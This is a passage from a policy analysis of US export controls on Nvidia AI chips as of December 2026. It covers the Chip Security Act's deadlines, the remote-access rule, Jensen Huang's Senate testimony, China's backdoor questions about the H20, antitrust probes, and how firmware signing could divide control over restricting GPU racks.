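The reporting rule has become weaker. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement, but in the June text it "may include" one. Commerce could also keep a record of every covered product's location and current user, but would not have to. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because inspectors could use it to verify compliance with a future international treaty. The record would also resemble CSET's proposal for one body that knows where each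 chip should be.

The deadlines have grown longer too. The Senate bill introduced in May 2025, published by the U.S. Congress, gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification. The June 2026 text would lead to roughly this timetable if it became law at the end of December:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
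| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule and basic requirement | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to | 2 more years | December 2030 |

At the recent pace of growth, a year's sales would account for about 60% of all the computing power sold by December 2027. Any of it exported before the deadline would need no mechanism until somebody moved or resold it. The Commerce Department could act earlier, and it could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

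### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which was very likely to pass. The NDAA sets US defence policy each year, and legislators often attach other measures to it. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control bills to the NDAA. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of it, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

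Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which drew on a Politico report. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described his approval as the last the measures needed. Negotiators expected to release the combined NDAA within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it, so details taken from the June amendment could still change.

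| Bill | Main effect | Consequence for hardware already abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires checks on exported AI chips | Applies when the hardware moves or changes hands |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines | None for GPUs |

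The AI Overwatch Act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced-chip sales. None of the three bills would order Nvidia to slow or disable a GPU.

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, so a contested measure has a better chance of becoming law if it is attached to one. But the measure can still be dropped before the final text appears. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's NDAA.

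### Did Nvidia say privately that it could comply?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The quote comes from a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

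Nvidia has not confirmed this. It did not respond to the magazine, and Foster said the representatives never put anything in writing. As a cosponsor, Foster also has an interest in showing that the bill is practical.

Foster's account is still plausible, because GPU signatures and delay measurements already exist. The industry association also had to speak for companies whose chips may lack these features, so it could reasonably call the methods untested at scale while Nvidia's engineers believed they could build one. "Potentially infeasible" is a much weaker objection to the June text, because that text would let Commerce accept ordinary inspections.

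Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Nvidia's reported answer was about finding chips, so it is not a promise that Nvidia could make deployed GPUs depend on a licence.

### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company can rent restricted GPUs in another country instead of smuggling them. Commerce addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

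Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's two main parts for AI hardware. The first requires a licence for advanced computing products used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The second requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Exporters must report transactions that use the exception.

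Under the rule, Nvidia and the server makers need to learn more about a buyer before a sale. If a Malaysian neocloud orders ten NVL72 racks, for example, the seller needs to find out whether the neocloud is American-owned, which will usually be easy. The seller also needs to know whether the neocloud will rent a significant share of its computing power to Chinese companies, which may depend on contracts the neocloud has not signed yet.

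Operators have the harder ongoing task of knowing who their customers are. A tenant might be a Singapore company whose parent is in Shanghai, or might resell its GPU time to someone else. Neither the HMC's readings nor attestation would show who owns the tenant.

The rule works through licences and does not require a new function in the chip, but Commerce could make regular attestation a condition of a licence. Commerce will generally have the most influence over an operator's next order, since export licences normally apply to a shipment or transfer and not to machines that have been running for years.

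### What Huang told the Senate

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the only witness at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls on 3 December 2026. Scott opened the hearing by listing smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls. He also asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

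Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to manufacturers and they had built them into computers. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, also report that Huang was asked about the customers of companies that rent out computing power. He replied that "obviously they're not my customers" and called the difficulty of knowing end users a real problem.

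In a written statement, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, expressed the belief that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. The statement listed several safeguards:

- Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling.
- A chief compliance officer and a vice-president of global intelligence, both new positions.
- A board committee to oversee national security and export controls.
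- A chief security officer who reports directly to Huang.

Fleet Intelligence is the only item on the list that collects information from deployed GPUs. Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the US would have to use it, and three days later Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. He also conceded in the written statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

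Huang's description of the supply chain fits the way Nvidia sells HGX boards. Dell may sell a server to a distributor, which sells it to a neocloud, which rents it to a laboratory whose name Nvidia may not know. The description was also convenient for Nvidia, which was under investigation, because it attributes the problem to other companies' customers.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is a difficult case for that defence. Senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and whether the chips had reached China. Huang said that Nvidia had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and was still investigating, including looking into affiliates it had learned about only from recent news reports. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Better ownership checks would have done more to reveal Megaspeed's affiliates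 than a new function on the GPU board.

### China's questions about the H20

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 and told it to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The H20 is a slower GPU that Nvidia makes for China. The US had just agreed to let H20 sales resume after blocking them in April.

The regulator said it was concerned because members of the US Congress had called for tracking functions in exported chips, as the Chip Security Act would have required. It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Its announcement included no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and soon afterwards published its wider argument against kill switches.

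News organisations reported in August that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to pause work on it. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia GPU for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April.

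Security fears explain only part of that fall. The American ban had already interrupted sales, and China wanted its companies to buy more domestic chips. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. A regulator that wanted to help Huawei would have had reason to ask about a backdoor whether or not it believed one existed.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened US policy by replacing a presumption against exporting the faster H200 to China with case-by-case review. By December, however, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s there and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

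### How much control each demand assumes

The Chip Security Act depends on someone being able to check on a chip after export. That is realistic for Blackwell GPUs if the operator cooperates, and inspectors can check Hopper GPUs. The bill does not depend on Nvidia being able to stop a GPU from working. It is weakest against smuggled machines, because their operators will not cooperate. Investigators can learn from a missing GPU where to start looking, but not where it went.

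The remote-access rule assumes that sellers and operators can learn who will use a data centre, mostly from business records, and it depends very little on Nvidia's control of the hardware. Huang's testimony suggests that Nvidia often lacks those records, so Commerce will need the operators' help.

The kind of operating licence Foster wants would require far more. Inspectors could check a licence that was only a legal document. If a GPU had to stop working when its licence expired, Nvidia could build that into future products, but it would again need operators to install the firmware on GPUs already in service.

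In its questions, the Chinese regulator assumed that Nvidia might already have a hidden way to track or disable the H20. The public manuals for Hopper servers describe no such way. The HMC flaw in Hopper boards would not be one either, because only someone who already controlled the host BMC could use it.

The regulator nevertheless had reasonable grounds to ask, because Chinese buyers cannot easily find out everything Nvidia's firmware does. Disconnecting a data centre from the internet would block remote commands, but it would not stop a time limit if Nvidia had built one in before the sale. Nvidia's documents and assurances can make a hidden function seem less likely, but buyers would need much deeper access to the firmware and the chip to rule one out.

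The American bill could make this dispute worse. The June text has no exception for chips sold legally to China, so a licensed H200 would also need a security mechanism. Commerce could choose inspections in China instead of tracking software, but the Chinese government would then have to allow inspectors to check the chips on behalf of the US.

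## The risks and benefits of relying on one vendor

Any government that enforced a rule through HGX boards or NVL72 racks would have to trust Nvidia to some extent, because only Nvidia can sign firmware for its GPUs. The government could still choose whether Nvidia also runs the checks, holds the results and decides when to restrict a machine.

### The case for Nvidia

Suppose a government wants every exported rack to prove its identity once a day. Nvidia could write the function once and fix a flaw for every server brand with a single release. If the government gave the task to server makers instead, more than two dozen companies might have to build the function into their own management software. Some would do it badly, and smugglers would look for the worst version.

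Server makers also have little money to spend on such work. Tom's Hardware reports that they struggle to keep a 10% margin on racks that cost millions of dollars. If Nvidia supplied finished trays, server makers would have to compete mainly on price.

BIS has few staff and would find it easier to supervise one company than dozens of server makers and hundreds of operators. Nvidia is an American company that needs export licences, so officials can question its engineers and penalise it if it breaks the rules. It is also the first seller of every one of these GPUs, though distributors in several countries may handle them afterwards.

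Nvidia also knows things about its hardware that outsiders would struggle to learn, partly because it runs so many GPUs in its own cloud. It plans to use anonymous fault data from the machines in Fleet Intelligence to predict failures. The same knowledge could help an inspector tell a broken GPU from one that somebody has moved.

Nvidia's expertise extends to other companies' controllers. Its paper *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how its security researchers analyzed AMI's BMC firmware without access to the source code. They found 18 flaws and wrote nine working attacks. One flaw let an attacker run code during a login attempt, before the BMC had checked the password. AMI then fixed the flaws with Nvidia's help.

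AMI's firmware runs in servers from many brands, so one flaw can affect a dozen server makers. Spreading control among those makers would therefore reduce the risk less than it would if each used different firmware.

These are good reasons to let Nvidia write the function but weaker reasons to let it decide when to use it, because engineers who know how to slow a GPU have no special insight into whether a customer has broken the law.

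### Policing its own customers

CSET saw a conflict of interest in letting Nvidia police its own customers, and the sums at stake can be large. Tom's Hardware cites quotes of $5 million to $7 million for a Vera Rubin rack, so a neocloud planning to buy 100 racks would be worth at least $500 million to Nvidia and its partners.

Investigators already depend partly on Nvidia's records. The Justice Department has subpoenaed the company as a witness in an investigation of whether Megaspeed and others broke export law, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). ABC News' sources said Nvidia was not the subject of the investigation.

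In Nvidia's defence, every company in the supply chain has a similar conflict of interest, and for small companies it is often worse. A $500 million order is less than half a percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, but it could decide whether a distributor survives. Nvidia also has far more to lose if the government restricts its exports.

That reply is convincing when smuggling is obvious but less so when the evidence is unclear. If 30 of a customer's 1,000 GPUs stopped reporting for a month, they might be under repair or they might have been smuggled to Shenzhen. Nvidia could decide in good faith to wait, but the delay would also protect its sales. If missed checks had to be reported to the regulator and Nvidia at the same time, Nvidia could not decide when the regulator learned of them.

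### Stolen keys and faulty updates

Anyone who stole Nvidia's firmware signing key could write firmware that Nvidia's GPUs would accept as genuine. In 2022, Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia that included two expired certificates for signing Windows software, and other people soon used them to sign malware. Those certificates could not sign GPU firmware, but the theft shows that attackers can steal signing material from Nvidia.

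The thief would still need to install the firmware, which normally requires administrator access to the host BMC. Flaws like those in AMI's firmware could provide that access. Nvidia could revoke the stolen key on hardware that supports this, such as the GB200 switch tray, but only the machines that received the revocation would be protected.

Dividing GPUs among several signing keys would change the size of a disaster more than the average damage. Suppose that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and that the thefts are independent:

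| | One key for all GPUs | Ten keys, each for a tenth of the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a thief gets at least one key | 1% | 9.6% |
| Share of GPUs exposed by one theft | 100% | 10% |
| Average share exposed per year | 1% | 1% |

If ten companies each held their own key, incidents would be more frequent but smaller. That is probably better when the hardware provides more than half of the world's AI computing power, because hospitals, banks and laboratories could move work to unaffected machines. But the ten companies might not protect their keys as well as Nvidia does.

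A faulty update is more likely than a stolen key. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Nvidia's firmware spreads more slowly because operators choose when to install it, and careful operators test it on a few machines first. A law that gave operators only a few days to install each release would remove much of that protection.

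Expiring permissions would add a new way for GPUs to fail. If a bug stopped GPUs from accepting renewals, all the machines with the same renewal date would slow down together, perhaps months after passing their tests. A grace period would give Nvidia time to fix the bug, but it would also let smuggled GPUs run at full speed for longer.

Most of this risk already exists, and attestation adds little to it because a failed check does not stop the GPU. If a failed check also restricted the GPU, the same mistake could shut down a customer's business.

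### Pressure from governments

A government could ask Nvidia to use a function for a purpose outside the agreed rule. For example, it might ask Nvidia to list a rival country's largest data centres using location checks meant to detect smuggling, or to stop renewing permissions in that country during a trade dispute.

Governments have already obtained concessions from Nvidia through approvals and licences. In 2020 China attached seven conditions to Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, and kept two of them secret. *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, that Nvidia agreed to keep critical technology outside the US to get the deal approved. Moolenaar said Nvidia's general counsel had disclosed this to Congress in private. He did not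 identify the technology or say whether the commitment still applied.

The US government has also used licences for more than national security. When it allowed sales of the H20 to China in August 2025, officials told Nvidia they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue. Nvidia told investors in its quarterly filing for the period to April 2026 that the government never published a regulation requiring the payment.

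Neither case involved a hidden function in a GPU. But Nvidia needs approvals from both governments, so it would struggle to refuse a determined request from either.

Governments can pressure Nvidia with or without an agreed enforcement function. They can already block its exports, and could demand secret firmware changes. A published function with a narrow legal purpose would at least give customers and courts a standard for judging Nvidia's conduct. If Nvidia slowed every GPU in a country, the operators would notice at once.

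However, Nvidia could copy a list of locations for another government agency without anyone outside the company noticing. The law would therefore need to limit who can see monitoring data and how long anyone can keep it. It could also require a court order for restrictions and let the operator appeal before the GPUs slow down.

### Would a legal duty shut out rivals?

If a law named Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as the accepted way to verify GPUs, a buyer could comply by choosing Nvidia, while AMD or a start-up would first have to build an equivalent and get it approved. The law would also give Nvidia fault data from customers who would otherwise have kept it private. That data, which no rival could collect, would help Nvidia predict failures better and so make its products more attractive.

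A law can avoid most of these risks by specifying the result instead of the tool. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act allows this, since Commerce could accept inspections in place of attestation for a rival's chips that lack it. Regulators could also require operators to send only the data needed for verification, which would rarely include temperatures or fault histories.

Nvidia argues that government rules have hurt it more than they have protected it. In the same filing, it said export controls affect it disproportionately because they don't cover some competitors' chips. Controls on sales can hurt Nvidia in this way even if a verification requirement built around its software would help it.

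### The competition cases against Nvidia

Competition authorities were already examining how Nvidia uses its position. The US Justice Department began a broad investigation under President Biden. It covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured chip buyers, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The investigation was still open in November. 杨 (2026), in *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查*, citing Semafor, says it is separate from the smuggling-related investigations of Megaspeed and Supermicro, and reports no sign that criminal charges against Nvidia are planned.

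The Justice Department is also looking at two Nvidia deals. One is the planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models. Officials want to know whether it would give Nvidia control over how models reach users. The other is a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq, in which Nvidia licensed technology and hired executives instead of buying the company. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials are examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review.

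European regulators have come closest to addressing bundled systems. In late 2024 the European Commission asked customers whether Nvidia tied its GPU products together commercially or technically, and whether contracts required them to buy networking equipment with GPUs, according to Business Standard's *EU probes Nvidia over potential bundling practices in AI chip market*. Such questionnaires are an early step and do not mean that the Commission found a violation. The question has become more relevant because the HGX B300 board includes Nvidia's network adapters.

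The Commission also questioned customers about Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software assigns jobs to GPUs. It asked whether Nvidia had offered discounts for buying GPU software and hardware together, according to Reuters' *EU watchdog probes potential Nvidia hardware bundling as it scrutinises Run:ai deal* (2024), and whether a company selling such a bundle would have a competitive advantage, according to Notebookcheck. The Commission cleared the purchase in December 2024. Nvidia has challenged the Commission's right to review such a small deal, and a court ruling was due in December 2026, according to Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026).

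EU regulators are scrutinising Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' hardware. Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, so its deal with Nvidia would not normally qualify for an EU review. The Run:ai judgment could affect whether the Commission can examine it anyway.

France has its own antitrust investigation into Nvidia. Investigators raided the company's local offices in September 2023, and the French authority later warned that the industry depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the authority's chief investigator said in July 2026 that the inquiry was nearly finished but gave no date for a decision. The inquiry was still pending in late October.

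China's case concerns the Mellanox conditions, which included a ban on bundling, according to Digital Watch's *China’s market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law*. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and made a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, but had not published final conclusions by 3 December 2026. According to Nvidia, the regulator objected that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them slower products, which US export rules required.

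Some antitrust cases involving Nvidia concern bundling, and the Run:ai review covered software for managing work on GPUs. None is publicly known to concern the HMC, Nvidia's control over firmware signatures or Fleet Intelligence. A future case might, if Nvidia made its monitoring software a condition of sale. Regulators could then ask whether the requirement was preventing smuggling or making it harder for customers to use another company's tools.

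### Would customers abroad leave?

Foreign buyers might choose other chips if Nvidia's could report on them or slow down on US government orders. In its filing, Nvidia warned that future licence conditions could require mechanisms that disable or impair GPUs after unauthorised use or movement, and that such features could reduce demand.

Nvidia also reported that export controls had already encouraged some customers to "design-out" American chips. It said proposed laws could hurt sales even if they never passed, citing China's questions about the H20. These statements come from the filing's section on risks to the company, so they are better evidence that the risk exists than of its size.

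For now, customers outside China have few other options, since the main alternatives to Nvidia's chips are also American or, in the case of Huawei's, scarce. A customer that needs thousands of powerful GPUs this year may accept a daily identity check to get them, especially if it speeds up an export licence.

The risk grows over time and with the strength of the control. A government planning its country's computing supply for the next decade might accept attestation from a server it could inspect, but it would have much more reason to avoid GPUs that another government could slow down. Restrictions could therefore push away some of the countries whose cooperation a rule would need.

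### Ways to divide the power

Several arrangements would limit what Nvidia can do alone:

| Arrangement | What Nvidia must still be trusted for | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware needs a second signature | Building chips that really check both signatures and have no way around them | In some designs for security chips; Nvidia's public update instructions for these boards mention only its own signature |
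| An independent verifier uses Nvidia's reference values | Correct values, and genuine certificates for each GPU's key | Yes, for example Intel's Trust Authority |
| Nvidia publishes the monitoring agent's code | The GPU firmware that answers the agent, and the cloud service that receives the data | Yes, for Fleet Intelligence |
| Outsiders audit the firmware | Signing the same version that the auditors examined | Audits of some BMC firmware do; whether outsiders have fully audited Nvidia's GPU firmware is unclear |
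| Server makers or operators hold the controls | GPU firmware that obeys their commands, though not for cutting the power | Yes, through the host BMC and power shelves |

The easiest improvement is an independent verifier, which could send results directly to the regulator so that Nvidia could not hide a failed check. Nvidia could still deceive the verifier by supplying a reference value for firmware with a secret function. Attestation proves that firmware matches an approved version, but not that the version is harmless.

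Audits can help with that weakness. Nvidia's study of AMI's firmware shows how much skilled outsiders can find even without the source code. But auditors would have to repeat their work for every release, and they might still miss a flaw in the chip itself.

Published agent code protects operators more than regulators, since a dishonest neocloud can also use it to fake the agent's unsigned readings.

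Leaving the controls with operators prevents Nvidia from abusing them, but then a rule works only if operators obey it. Server makers are slightly more independent of the user, but they want to sell more servers and may have no access after delivery. Their controls would be most useful as a backup when a court or inspector can order the operator to act.

Requiring a second signature is the largest change. It is practical because Caliptra, an open-source root-of-trust design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed together, lets a chip require signatures from both its owner and its manufacturer. It could, however, slow urgent security fixes.

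A requirement that firmware carry a second signature would be hard to add to existing boards. If their hardware checks only Nvidia's signature, new firmware could require a second one, but Nvidia could later sign a replacement that did not. A dependable requirement would need hardware support in future GPUs.

### Who could restrict one rack?

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud has bought a 72-GPU rack from Lenovo. Nvidia writes firmware that runs the GPUs at half power unless they have a valid permission, which lasts 90 days. Under Nvidia-only signing, Nvidia signs both the firmware and the permissions. Under two-party signing, an independent inspectorate also has a key, and the rack's hardware can check both signatures.

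| Decision | Nvidia-only signing | Two-party signing |
|---|---|---|
| Release the new firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia and the inspectorate |
| Install it on the rack | Neocloud, normally after Lenovo supplies it | The same |
| Slow the rack by not renewing its permission | Nvidia | Depends on how many signatures a renewal needs |
| Remove the restriction with newer firmware | Nvidia and the neocloud | Nvidia, the inspectorate and the neocloud |

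The neocloud can prevent the restriction under either system by refusing to install the firmware. Lenovo can delay it. A regulator has no technical role but could make installation a condition of the neocloud's next export licence.

Once the neocloud installs the firmware, it loses its veto if the hardware blocks a return to older versions. If only Nvidia can sign permissions, it could then slow the rack by not renewing its permissions for 90 days. Nvidia could also quietly renew permissions for a favoured customer that had broken the rules.

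Two-party signing does not automatically solve this. If every renewal needs both signatures, either Nvidia or the inspectorate can slow the rack by refusing to sign, so more parties can restrict it than if Nvidia signed alone. If one signature is enough, the rack slows down only when both refuse, but either of them can keep a rule-breaker's rack running, and a thief needs only one of the two keys to forge permissions.

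Adding a third signer and requiring any two of the three signatures to renew a permission would give a better balance. No single party could stop the rack or keep it running, and a thief would need two keys. If each key has the same 1% yearly chance of theft, the chance of losing at least two in a year is about 0.03%, compared with 2% for a two-key system in which either key is enough.

The third key could go to an organisation the neocloud trusts, such as a Malaysian regulator. The US government might object that this regulator and the inspectorate could together keep the rack running after Washington wanted it slowed, but the neocloud would probably consider that a reason to accept the firmware.
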